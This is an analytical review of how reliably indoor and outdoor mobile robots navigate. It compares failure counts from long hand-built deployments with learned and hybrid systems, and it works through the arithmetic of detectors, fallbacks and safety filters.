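A robot in service spends most of its time in easy places, and its failures come from situations it meets over hours or months of driving. Contests and laboratory trials are too short to show many of these failures. Four research groups have published detailed records of indoor robots that drove between 42 and 1,006 km among people. All four groups used hand-built navigation, and each counted failures differently.

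### Two marathons

*The Office Marathon* (Marder-Eppstein et al., 2010) describes how a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, drove 26.2 miles (42 km) around the office of the robotics company Willow Garage. The run took about 30 hours at up to 0.45 m/s. Nobody cleared the office beforehand, and typical doorways left 5 cm of clearance on each side of the robot. People crowded around it and sometimes cornered it on purpose. The paper reports no human intervention, although staff plugged in and unplugged the charger whenever the robot emailed a request.

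If a robot drives 42 km without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it averages at least 14 km between failures. This holds only if the run was the first attempt. The team's goal was to complete one marathon without incident, and the paper doesn't report how many attempts that took. A robot that needed help every 20 km on average would have a 12% chance of completing a marathon without help, so a team that kept trying would need about eight attempts on average.

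A run without intervention can also include goals the robot never reached. The PR2 robot's global planner treated it as a circle while the local planner used its real outline, so the global planner sometimes planned a route through a half-closed door that the robot couldn't fit through. According to Marder-Eppstein and colleagues, the robot would then struggle at the door until its goal timed out and it received another one elsewhere. It couldn't report that it was stuck because the detector they tried gave too many false alarms.

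They also relaxed a safety rule to keep the robot moving. Ideally the software would have treated all unseen space as an obstacle, but the tilting laser scanned too slowly for that. Instead, it treated a patch of floor as free once the sensors had covered three-quarters of the space above it. In 15 separate test runs on the real robot, the robot touched something once, scraping the foot of a tripod that was below the 6 cm minimum height its sensors could detect.

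Ten years later, *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) reported a test of Navigation2, the package now usually called Nav2. Two robots of different makes repeatedly drove a 300 m route at Rey Juan Carlos University in Spain, through a busy corridor, over a bridge and through a laboratory's narrow doorway. The paper reports 37.4 miles (60 km) of travel in 22.8 hours, with no collisions, emergency stops or unfinished tasks.

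These figures can't all be right. Both robots had a speed limit of 0.45 m/s, at which 22.8 hours of non-stop driving covers 37 km. At their reported average of 0.37 m/s, they would have covered about 30 km. Either the distance is too high or the time is too low. The team published its logs, so readers could check which.

The robots ran 168 recovery behaviours, or one every 8 minutes by the reported time. Most had one of two causes. In crowds the planner often found no route, so the robot cleared its map of obstacles and, if that didn't help, waited for the students to move. In long, repetitive corridors full of people, the robot could no longer estimate its position reliably and spun on the spot to relocalise. Macenski and colleagues argue that many recoveries are not generally a sign of poor performance, because the system solved these problems by itself. That seems fair, but the count still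 shows how often the robots got into difficulty. With the same software on the same route, one robot needed 3.3 recoveries per mile and the other 5.3, so the rate depends on the machine as well as the navigation code.

The researchers also occasionally asked students to move when they stood exactly where a robot was heading, which took less than a minute in total. They called this "passive assistance" and blamed the program that set the goals. A delivery company would probably count each request as a call for help.

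### A thousand kilometres of corridors

The CoBots, four wheeled robots at Carnegie Mellon University, ran errands and escorted visitors between 2011 and 2014. *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that they drove 1,006.1 km in 1,279.5 hours, over 3,199 deployments on 12 floors, one of them at New York University. Operators had to correct a robot's estimate of its own position in 196 of the deployments, sometimes more than once, although the university announced that the robots worked "without human supervision". The corrections in the paper's table add up to 222, an average of one every 4.5 km or 5.8 hours.

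The 222 corrections cover only localisation and exclude incidents in which the robots were left waiting or obstructed. The CoBots had no arms, so they relied on people to operate the lifts and emailed the researchers if nobody helped. One robot sent an email after waiting more than five minutes at a lift. Somebody once blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes, and the researchers then made the robots pass that person's office more slowly to reduce the noise.

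More than 80% of the corrections came within the first half kilometre of a deployment. Biswas and Veloso attribute this to operators entering inaccurate starting positions. That may be the main reason, but the average deployment was only 0.31 km long, so much of the driving probably took place in the first half kilometre anyway.

The CoBots also drove along many glass walls without coming close to hitting one. The researchers achieved this by restricting each robot to virtual corridors on the map, rather than by improving its sensors, so it would never swerve towards space that the sensors wrongly showed as free. If people blocked the way, it stopped and asked them to move. The restriction made the robots less flexible but removed a whole class of failure, though it works only while the robot's estimate of its position is accurate.

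### Months in an office and a care home

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) describes robots meant to serve for long periods rather than cover long distances. The robots checked fire doors in an English security company's offices and guided visitors in a Viennese care home. Over four deployments in 2014 and 2015, they covered 116 km and were available for a total of 104 days, including nights and charging. A run ended when the system failed beyond recovery or needed expert help it had not requested. The longest run lasted 28 days.

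In 2014 the robots managed 36 runs, which lasted 28 hours on average. Most ended because the project's own software crashed or froze. After a year of repairs, there were seven runs in 2015, with an average of 8.9 days and 9.7 km each. Hawes and colleagues also say how those seven ended:

- Four ended because of faults outside the project's own components. In the 28-day run, the motors stopped responding to commands, which a firmware update later fixed.
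- Two ended because of bugs in the project's own software.
- One ended when a decorator switched the robot off.

No run in 2015 ended because the planner chose a bad path, but the robots often got stuck. They made 2,288 recovery attempts that year, and 900 succeeded, meaning the robot then went at least a minute and a metre without another failure. That is one successful recovery for every 75 m of travel. The success rate was 54% after something pressed the bumper, 42% when the planner had no valid path, and only 6% when the wheels were stuck on carpet.

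Many of these recoveries needed human help. Pressing the bumper cut power to the wheels, and the robot then asked anyone nearby to push it clear. This worked 177 times in 2015, or once every 380 m. Because bystanders could do this without training, their help didn't count as an expert intervention and didn't end the run.

### How the definition changes the failure rate

The table converts these records to average intervals between failures. Where a group reported no failures, it gives the 95% lower confidence limit from the rule of three. Marathon 2 reports its distance inconsistently, so the table gives ranges for it.

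| Deployment | Event counted | Number | Distance between events | Time between events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office Marathon | Human help, except with charging | 0 | At least 14 km | At least 10 hours |
| Marathon 2 | Collision or emergency stop | 0 | At least 10–20 km | At least 7.6 hours |
| Marathon 2 | Automatic recovery | 168 | 180–360 m | 8 minutes |
| CoBots | Operator corrects position | 222 | 4.5 km | 5.8 hours |
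| STRANDS, 2015 | Run ends | 7 | 9.7 km | 8.9 days |
| STRANDS, 2015 | Successful recovery | 900 | 75 m | 1.7 hours |

The two STRANDS rows describe the same robots in the same months, but the distances differ by a factor of about 130. The 9.7 km for STRANDS and the 4.5 km for the CoBots are not comparable measures of reliability. A CoBot that lost its position needed an operator, while a STRANDS robot returned to a charging station at a known location and reset its position there. The groups also measured different things, and neither published the other's measure.

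The gap between the two STRANDS rows suggests that the robot degraded gracefully. Most failures were mild, and the robot recovered from them, often with a bystander's help. It also logged each failure and asked for help on its screen and aloud. These records therefore provide better evidence than the contest results do that hand-built systems can fail mildly, at least in buildings their engineers know well.

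### How far learned systems have driven

*Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest thing to a long delivery run with learned controllers. A four-legged robot with wheels at the ends of its legs drove 8.3 km on mock deliveries in a district of Zurich, or about 82 minutes of motion at its average speed of 1.68 m/s. One neural network set the robot's speed and direction ten times a second, and another moved the legs and wheels. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning in simulation.

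The rest of the system was hand-built. Someone spent about 90 minutes scanning the district with a handheld laser, and an expert then drew a graph of permitted routes. The robot located itself by matching its lidar readings to the scan, and a shortest-path algorithm chose the route. Separate software detected people and marked a 50 cm zone around each one as an obstacle.

The paper says that the robot needed "minimal human intervention" without giving a number, so nobody can work out a rate. It does describe three situations in which the researchers stepped in:

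- Children were in the robot's way. The researchers stopped it as a precaution, although they thought it would probably have gone round them safely.
- Tall grass had grown over a path since the scan. The robot stopped safely in front of it, and the researchers told it to plan another route.
- The robot lost its position in places with few distinctive features, such as long corridors. It kept avoiding obstacles but couldn't reach its goal until it had worked out where it was.

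The second and third problems came from an outdated map and from localisation, both hand-built. The learned controllers worked well in both cases. If each situation came up at least once during the 8.3 km, the average distance between interventions was at most 2.8 km, which is shorter than the CoBots' 4.5 km. The comparison means little, since a city street is harder to navigate than a corridor and the CoBot figure counts only position resets.

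Lee and colleagues also compared their navigation network with a conventional planner in a simulated copy of a real site, with ten trials each. The network failed less often and was the only method that never collided. The planner sometimes took more than a second to update its route, while the network needed about a third of a millisecond. However, the planner's designers made it for ordinary walking robots, which are slower, so the mismatch probably caused some of its trouble. The network's failures came from its limited memory. It stored its last 20 positions, spaced 50 cm apart, so it could get stuck when it searched for a way round for more than about 10 m.

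A second line of work lets a robot keep learning while it drives. In *Lifelong Autonomous Improvement of Navigation Foundation Models in the Wild*, Stachowicz, Ignatova and Levine (2025) trained LiReN, a camera-based policy, on existing robot data and then let it improve by reinforcement learning where it was deployed. According to the *LiReN* project page, the robot at first sometimes hit obstacles that were hard to see against the background, but drove without collisions after this training. The page gives no distance, hours or number of interventions. The policy ran inside a hand-built supervisor that chose goals, monitored the battery, triggered recovery behaviours and kept the robot out of forbidden zones. STRANDS relied on much the same safeguards.

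*SELFI* (2024) reports that just two hours of learning on the robot taught it to avoid small and transparent obstacles that it had not met before. The robot thus learned to deal with a kind of invisible obstacle that the CoBot engineers had to plan around with virtual corridors. But two hours of training can't show how often the new behaviour fails.

*AllDayNav* (2026) is a more recent attempt at lifelong learning. Its main experiment was in simulated buildings, and it also tested a four-legged robot in a laboratory, a living room and a home. The robot sent its sensor data over a 5G connection to a remote server that held its memory and did the learning. Relying on the connection and server adds a possible failure that an onboard planner doesn't have, although the robot used an onboard lidar to avoid obstacles.

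Competitions may produce longer records. In the Earth Rover Challenge, AI systems and people drive the same kind of small rover on the same missions, at 14 sites around the world. The best AI scored 15.4 against a human score of 42.0 in 2024, and 23.78 against 30.0 in 2025. The organisers say the gap is closing fast, but part of the change comes from the drop in the human score, which suggests that the missions or the drivers were different. The 2026 contest lists three rovers for a new marathon category, but a score alone would not show how often the rovers needed rescuing.

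No learned navigation system seems to have a public record comparable to those of the four hand-built systems, which cover tens of kilometres or weeks of driving and include a count of interventions. A learned system would have to drive about 14 km without help to show with 95% confidence that it needs help less often than the CoBots needed position resets. At 1 m/s, that takes under four hours. Showing that its runs last as long as those of STRANDS in 2015 would be much harder, requiring about 27 days without a run ending.

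### Why the long records favour hand-built systems

The simplest reason is that the hand-built systems have had more time to improve. Three of their four records come from one family of software. The Office Marathon tested an early version of the ROS navigation package, STRANDS used ROS packages for localisation and planning, and Marathon 2 tested the successor. By 2020 more than 1,000 papers mentioned the original package, and thousands of hours of other people's failures had presumably shaped its settings and recovery behaviours. A single year of repairs made the average STRANDS run nearly eight times as long. The learned systems above are mostly first versions, so their short records are weak evidence of what they could achieve after ten years of similar work.

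The choice of site matters at least as much. With the CoBots' original localisation method, a robot drove 5.58 km on average between corrections on the seventh floor of their main building, but only 0.62 km on the fourth, where movable furniture hid most of the walls. Two-thirds of the deployments were on the seventh floor and about 5% on the fourth. Had the robots driven equal distances on those two floors, they would have averaged 1.1 km between corrections. A later method, which also used furniture as a temporary reference, raised the fourth-floor average to 4.42 km.

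Operators also make sites easier by restricting where the robot goes. Hawes and colleagues marked "no go" zones on the map and placed the permitted routes by hand. Their software also learned which routes had caused failures and at what times, and avoided them later. This improves the service, but the robot stops producing evidence about the places where it used to fail. The successful recoveries in the security company's offices still clustered around doors and desks, much as the theory of inflated obstacles would predict. An earlier CoBot paper, *Localization and Navigation of the CoBots Over Long-term Deployments*, likewise found that changes in the building made localisation less certain at only a few locations.

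The robots' low speed also made failures less likely. Both marathons limited their robots to 0.45 m/s, about a third of walking pace, though one of the two robots in Marathon 2 could have driven at 1.5 m/s. A slow robot has more time to react and strays less from its path, so these results are weak evidence of how the same software would behave at full speed.

Published records are also selective. A group whose robot breaks down after 5 km has little reason to write a paper about the distance, and a company has even less reason to tell its customers. The wording also tends to be favorable and vague. "Without human supervision" and "minimal human intervention" could describe anything from one rescue a month to one an hour. These habits affect both learned and hand-built systems, but they probably distort the comparison more where records are short, because a short run is more likely to be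 free of failures by luck.

Because of these biases, the long record for hand-engineered systems and the lack of one for learned systems are weak evidence about the designs themselves. But the biases don't show that learned systems would do as well in long service.

### What stops a robot in service

The recorded causes lie mostly outside the local planner, which is the part of the system that most comparisons test. Localisation was a main cause of recoveries in Marathon 2 and one of the three reasons for stopping the robot in Zurich. It also caused all the counted CoBot interventions, but only because the researchers counted no other kind. Crashes and freezes in the project's own software ended most of the STRANDS runs in 2014, and faults outside the project's components ended four of the seven runs in 2015. A learned local planner would not prevent most of these failures if it used the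 same map, position estimate, motors and supporting software. It might help more with the hundreds of smaller delays at doors and desks.

Commercial robots can't settle the comparison between learned and hand-engineered navigation. Sidewalk delivery robots have long combined hand-written rules and state machines with separate neural networks for perception, and many can call a person for remote help. If such a robot stops in the road, the cause could be a network that missed an obstacle, a rule that forbade the only way around, a slow remote operator or a flat battery. A bystander's video would look the same in all four cases, so identifying the cause requires the operator's logs. A report that only labels the robot "AI-driven" gives no evidence about learned navigation.

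Robotaxis have a better official record because American law requires companies to report safety defects. In May 2025 Waymo, a robotaxi company, recalled earlier versions of its software because the cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers. In December 2025 it filed another recall because its cars could drive past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. In the incident that led the federal road-safety regulator to investigate, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus. The first defect looks like a perception problem and the second more like a mistake in deciding when to proceed, but this is a guess from the behaviour. Waymo's software combines learned and hand-built parts, and here too the defect descriptions don't show which were responsible.

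The school-bus case also shows that one repair may not be enough. Waymo updated its software to prevent the violations, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported more of them afterward. It would be useful to know whether engineers changed a rule or retrained a network, because a quick fix is one of the main advantages claimed for hand-built code.

Incident reports don't give the denominator needed to calculate a failure rate either. Suppose one delivery company has 20 reported collisions in a year and another has five. If the first drove 2 million km and the second 100,000 km, the first had 10 collisions per million km and the second had 50. Without the distances, the first company looks four times worse, even though its collision rate is lower. The number of vehicles in a recall doesn't help, because it is a count of cars that ran the software, not of how often they encountered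 a given situation, such as a school bus. To estimate $f_i$, the probability of failing in one kind of situation, an investigator would need the number of times robots encountered it, including those when the robot behaved correctly and nobody filed a report.

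## Experiments on systems that combine learning with hand-built parts

When a robot mixes learned and hand-built parts, its behaviour alone rarely shows which part failed. Researchers can learn more by repeating the same task with one part added, removed or replaced, and recording which failures appear or disappear. These experiments also test the common hope that a fallback will catch whatever the main system gets wrong.

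### Learning only the planner's settings

Adaptive planner parameter learning (APPL) covers methods like the one Xu and colleagues tested, in which a network adjusts a hand-built planner's settings. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, wrote the planner as a function

$$a = G(x;\theta),$$

where $x$ is the sensor data, the robot's state and its goal, $\theta$ the planner's settings and $a$ the motion command. APPL leaves $G$ alone and trains a policy to choose $\theta$. For the dynamic window approach, $\theta$ is eight numbers: the top speed and turn rate, how many of each to test, three cost weights and the inflation radius. In *APPLR* (2020), a version that learns by reinforcement learning, the policy picks a new set every two seconds.

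Another version, APPLI, learns from a person's corrections:

1. A person follows the robot while it uses its default settings. When it fails or drives badly, the person takes it back a little way and steers it through the difficult spot.
2. An optimiser searches for settings with which the planner would have given nearly the same commands as the person.
3. A classifier learns to recognise each kind of difficult spot and to report how confident it is.
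4. On later trips, the robot uses the special settings only if that confidence is at least 0.8. Otherwise it keeps the defaults.

Four corrections cut the average time on an unfamiliar physical course from 109 to 59 seconds, over five runs each, with a stuck run counted as 200 seconds. Xiao and colleagues then removed the confidence check and ran the planner on 300 simulated courses. When the system had learned from only two corrections, it was 31% slower than the default planner if the check was removed and about 1% faster if it was kept. When the system had learned from all four, removing the check made no significant difference. The fallback to default settings thus mattered most when the system had learned from few corrections. These travel times don't show how many runs ended in a collision.

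*APPLV* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger network for the same job, a vision-language model first trained on pictures and text. The model receives a drawn overhead view of the laser scan, the route and the robot, and outputs planner settings. Each prediction takes about 0.4 seconds on a separate computer with a graphics chip. That is too slow for steering in tight spaces, but the planner can keep driving with its current settings during each prediction.

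The study is most useful as a test of the hand-built part, because the team attached the same kind of tuner to four local planners. One of them, DDP, came second in the 2025 BARN Challenge. The table compares the tuner with an expert's hand-written rules for changing the settings. The simulated results cover 300 unseen BARN courses and the physical results cover two courses, with three runs on each course.

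| Planner | Simulation, expert's rules | Simulation, APPLV | Robot, expert's rules | Robot, APPLV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic window approach | 82.5% | 87.2% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Timed elastic band | 86.6% | 90.3% | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Path integral control | 84.5% | 89.7% | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| DDP | 89.5% | 94.3% | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

With APPLV, the four planners were within about 7 percentage points of each other in simulation. On the robot, two completed all 12 runs and the other two completed 3 of 12. Lu and colleagues blame the costmap. The two weaker planners came from the standard ROS package and relied on a global route through the costmap. Small localisation errors can distort the costmap until inflated obstacles block that route. The two stronger planners were the team's own code and worked mostly from the current laser scan. If that explanation is right, better settings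 could not help, because the fault was in the costmap. But the two pairs differed in both planning method and software, and Xu and colleagues' robot had completed all nine runs with learned settings for the dynamic window approach, so the method itself may not be at fault. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, lists sensitivity to how the modules connect as a general limitation of hybrid planners.

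Both APPL papers argue that a learned tuner inherits the safety of the planner underneath. This is true only if the tuner chooses settings with which the planner is safe, and the tuner can change the inflation radius. With the expert's rules, the timed elastic band collided in 0.6% of simulated runs and ran out of time in 12.8%. With APPLV after reinforcement learning, the same planner collided in 8.9% and ran out of time in 0.7%. The success rate rose by 4 percentage points, but collisions became 15 times as common. APPLV's collision and timeout figures may have been swapped by mistake, since the same tuner had 0.8% collisions and 9.2% timeouts before reinforcement learning. If they are correct, the tuner replaced safe timeouts with collisions. A fixed lower limit on the inflation radius would guard against this, but someone would again have to choose it by hand.

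### Switching between two planners

*Learning whom to trust in navigation* (Dey, Sadek and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with a classical planner that works from a map, a neural planner, and a high-level policy that learns from experience which of the two should drive at each moment. The system is based on the idea that both kinds of planner fail in patterns that depend on the scene. For example, mapping software reconstructs some objects and areas more easily than others. The team trained all the networks in simulation and reports significant gains, particularly on a real LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot. These gains suggest that the two planners often fail in different places, because switching between them could not help otherwise.

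The high-level policy is itself a network and can meet situations unlike its training data. The thesis *Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction* (2024) raises this objection and uses a hand-written rule instead. The dynamic window approach follows the route, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning takes over when an unexpected obstacle appears on it. The reason for this division, according to *Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* (2024), is that the classical planner is better at following a route and the learned one copes better with unexpected or moving obstacles. In the thesis's real-world tests, the combination reached its goals faster and without collisions. Engineers can read such a rule, but it covers only the situations its author thought of.

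How often a robot needs the second planner depends on the setting. Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, measured this among pedestrians, using 8.7 hours of recordings of people driving two robots around a busy university campus. They gave four hand-built navigation systems the same sensor data and a goal 10 m ahead, then compared each planned path with the path the person drove. They measured the difference by Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point on one path lies from the other.

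The standard ROS planner, with default settings and no special treatment of people, stayed within 1 m of the human path in over 80% of situations. It did better than three systems that engineers had designed for use around people. In about 5% of situations, the hand-built planners were more than 3 m from the human path. Raj and colleagues looked at 50 of these situations and found that they often required some social reasoning. In one, the robot had to approach a queue of people slowly and predict that they would make room.

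A behaviour-cloned policy matched the human paths better than the ROS planner on recordings similar to its training data. It did much worse on new situations staged in a laboratory, while the ROS planner did about as well as before. The team therefore trained a classifier to predict when the ROS planner's path would be far from a person's, and a cloned policy to drive only in those cases. On each set of recordings, the combination performed about as well as the better single planner.

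Volunteers then rated the robots in three encounters: a head-on approach, an intersection and a narrow doorway. The combination had the highest average score in four of the six pairings of robot and encounter, and came a close second in the other two. In most runs on the wheeled robot, the cloned policy alone failed to reach its goal or needed a person to prevent a collision. To prevent collisions, the combination used a separate rule rather than the classifier. The rule forced the robot back to the ROS planner for a few seconds whenever it came too close to an obstacle. The team set the distance and duration by hand for each robot and location, so the combination still needed on-site tuning.

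### Detecting unfamiliar input and recovering

A system can monitor the learned policy and intervene when the policy's input looks unfamiliar, rather than choose between planners. *Fare* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) adds such a monitor to camera-based policies that imitate human driving. The method, later renamed InFeR, works in four steps.

1. During training, the network compresses each image into a short list of numbers. Training rewards it for keeping what helps predict the driver's action and for keeping the numbers close to a standard bell curve.
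2. On the road, the monitor scores how far the numbers for the current image are from that bell curve. If one number has mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, it adds $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$ to the score. With $\sigma = 1$, a mean of 0.5 adds 0.125 and a mean of 3 adds 4.5.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software works out which part of the image raised it most.
4. The robot turns away if the cause is to one side, and otherwise retraces its recent movements. After a set number of failed attempts, it stops and calls for help.

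The team created each kind of failure 20 times with a four-legged robot. The table shows the results for DECISION, one of the two policies they modified. In the last column, the robot still detected failures but chose its recovery moves at random.

| Situation | Right response | Detected | Handled | Handled with random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras blacked out | Call for help | 20 | 20 | 20 |
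| Dead end | Call for help | 20 | 19 | 15 |
| Clutter with a nearby way out | Recover | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Moving obstacle close by | Recover | 18 | 17 | 11 |

Removing information about the problem's location eliminated 14 of the 51 successes in the last three rows, although detection was no worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing where to move, as well as from the alarm. The other policy was GNM, one of the models that Guerrier and colleagues tested. With the monitor, it handled 14 of 20 close moving obstacles and 19 of 20 unreachable goals.

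The DECISION robot also drove a 300 m route from a cluttered indoor plaza into a park with wooded paths, without human help. It recovered from three failures. When it got stuck in clutter, it backed up and turned until it found a way through. When it got stuck in a corner, it turned right and continued. It also headed towards a railing, which the training data did not include, then backed up and realigned itself with the path. Without the monitor, any of the three could have ended the run. However, a single 300 m run without human help is very little evidence of reliability, because by the rule of three it is compatible with a robot that needs help every 100 m on average.

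The threshold in step 3 comes from conformal prediction, a method that uses recordings of normal driving to limit false alarms. If the user chooses a 5% limit, at most about 5% of normal segments should trigger an alarm, which is up to about 18 false alarms an hour with ten-second segments. The limit holds only when normal driving resembles the recordings, and the method does not limit missed failures. To measure those, a team has to produce failures itself, so it can test only the kinds it has thought of.

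### A learned motion model inside a planner

*EGT* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) used the learned part for a narrower task. Execution-grounded traversability (EGT) is an estimate of whether a wheeled robot will manage to follow a given path over rough ground. Older methods check how far the ground would tilt the robot at each point. But a robot can recover from a brief tilt, or slide sideways into a ditch without tilting much.

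At each planning step, the planner proposes 100 straight paths. For each one, a network predicts 30 versions of what the robot and its hand-built steering controller might actually do. The score is the share of predictions that stay close to the path and get most of the way along it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{sideways error}_i \le 1\text{ m and progress}_i \ge 80\%\right].$$

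The planner normally discards paths that score below 0.8. It ranks the rest by how close they should bring the robot to its goal and by the average of the worst 10% of predictions, the CVaR measure described earlier. The robot drives the best path, stops and plans again. If every path scores below 0.8, the planner lowers the threshold. If none reaches a minimum score, the robot does not move.

Mundane and colleagues trained the network on 8,808 simulated drives over seven terrains and tested the whole system on three terrains, with 50 runs per method on each. A run failed if the robot tipped over or got stuck.

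| Method | Terrain 1 | Terrain 2 | Terrain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGT | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| GP-navigation | 40% | 46% | 26% |
| TAL | 34% | 48% | 46% |

GP-navigation builds a statistical map of the ground's height as it drives and needs no training. TAL is a learned model of how the robot moves from one moment to the next. The team trained it on the same simulated drives as EGT, so the amount of data can't explain the large difference between the two. The difference more likely comes from EGT predicting the whole drive at once, with the controller's corrections included, or from the different rules for choosing a path. All these runs were in simulation, but the team also demonstrated the system on a real robot in three outdoor trials, where it correctly rejected paths blocked by a lamp post and a low branch.

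The most informative experiment removed a hand-written geometric calculation from the network's input, which describes how the robot would sit on the ground and where its wheels would touch. In a separate test, the robot failed on 52 of 650 simulated paths. With the calculation, EGT accepted four of those 52 and wrongly rejected 13 of the 598 safe paths. After the team retrained it without the calculation, it accepted 37 of the 52 unsafe paths, so the learned model needed the hand-written geometry to recognise danger well.

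### A filter on the commands

Designers can also leave the policy as it is and correct its commands just before they reach the wheels. A control barrier function does this with a quantity $h(x)$ that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. At every moment the filter picks the command $u$ closest to the policy's own command that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma\,h(x).$$

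This lets $h$ shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero, so in theory it never becomes negative. The constant $\gamma$ sets how late the robot may brake.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 20 cm away. If $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ the robot's speed, then $h = d - 0.2$ and $dh/dt = -v$, and the condition becomes

$$v \le \gamma\,(d-0.2).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 per second and the policy commands a steady 1 m/s. The filter changes nothing until the robot is 1.2 m from the wall. At 0.5 m, it limits the speed to 0.3 m/s. Three seconds after the filter first intervenes, the robot is 0.25 m from the wall and barely moving.

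The guarantee depends on the model, which in this version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. The filter requires braking at 1 m/s² when it first intervenes, so a robot that can brake at only 0.4 m/s² would hit the wall at 0.2 m/s. Designers can prevent this by including the braking distance in $h$, if they know how well the robot brakes.

An over-cautious filter causes deadlock. In the earlier example, the 40 cm robot would have 3 cm on each side in the middle of the 46 cm gap. If the filter keeps the robot's edge at least 5 cm from every box, the policy steers correctly at the opening, but the filter stops the robot with its centre about 10 cm short of it. A policy with no memory then receives the same scan and gives the same forward command indefinitely, so the robot is stuck even though the policy and the filter are both working as designed. With a 2 cm margin, the robot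 would slow to about 7 cm/s and get through. Hand-built planners have the same problem with padding, but here the margin blocks a learned policy that may have been able to drive through the gap.

A system with a filter therefore needs a way to recover from halts, such as a timer that makes the robot back up and try another approach, although LiCS-KI still failed at the tightest corners despite being able to reverse. Training the policy with the filter switched on should also help, because the halts then occur during training and the policy can learn to avoid them.

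### Does a fallback remove the failure tail?

Any fallback that depends on a detector makes two kinds of error. It misses some dangers, and it interrupts some ordinary driving. Let $p$ be the share of situations in which the main system would fail, $m$ the detector's miss rate and $a$ its false-alarm rate. Let $r$ be the chance that the fallback fails in a dangerous situation, and $q$ the chance that it fails in an ordinary one. If the main system never fails in ordinary situations, the combined failure rate is

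$$F = p\,[m+(1-m)r] + (1-p)\,a\,q.$$

The detector in EGT's test had a miss rate of 4 in 52 (7.7%) and a false-alarm rate of 13 in 598 (2.2%). The table uses these as realistic rates and gives the failures per 10,000 situations, assuming the fallback fails in 15% of dangerous situations and 1% of ordinary ones.

| Dangerous situations | Without the fallback | With the fallback | Caused by false alarms |
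|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 23.7 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The fallback removes three-quarters of a poor system's failures but more than doubles a good system's. At these rates, it causes more failures than it prevents once dangers are rarer than about 1 in 3,600. Almost all the added failures come from false alarms, because ordinary situations are so much more common than dangerous ones. The risk-gated specialist built by He and colleagues similarly turned some successes into failures. If the fallback is a harmless pause, $q$ is zero and false alarms add no failures, but the operator still has to deal with them. At 1 danger in 1,000, the detector would raise about 24 false alarms for every real one.

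Adjusting the threshold may not eliminate the last failures either. In all four cases where EGT accepted an unsafe path, it had predicted success all 30 times, so its estimated chance of success was 100%. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 1 would have caught none of the four and rejected another 104 safe paths. The miss rate is also uncertain, because four misses in 52 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%.

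### When both parts fail together

A backup is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the main system. If a policy fails on 1 trip in 1,000 and its backup independently fails on 1 in 100 of those, both fail on 1 trip in 100,000. If both also fail on 1 trip in 10,000 because of a glass door that neither can detect, the joint failure rate rises to about 11 in 100,000. Nearly all of these failures come from the door, so improving either part's software would hardly reduce them.

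For example, suppose a robot with the barrier filter approaches a glass door, and its lidar measures the wall 3 m behind the door. When the robot hits the door, the filter still allows speeds of up to 2.8 m/s, so it passes on the policy's command of 1 m/s unchanged. The inequality holds throughout the crash because $h$ describes the measured wall.

The tests in six homes by Gervet and colleagues give a rough idea of how often two systems can fail on the same search. The classical system failed in 12 of 60 searches and the modular one in six. If their failures were unrelated, both would be expected to fail in about one search, but both failed in four. An overlap that large would occur by chance in only about one in 80 such experiments. Some searches were probably hard for any robot, and errors from the shared depth camera probably contributed too. Even a robot that always chose the better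 system for each search would have failed four times, only two fewer than the modular system alone.

Whether the planner is learned or hand-built, a separate source of information, such as a bumper or a sonar, adds more protection than separate software that uses the planner's sensor. Monitoring the shared sensor helps with obvious faults. For example, Wang and colleagues' robot detected blacked-out cameras every time. But when a lidar measures a believable distance through a glass door, a monitor has nothing unusual to detect.
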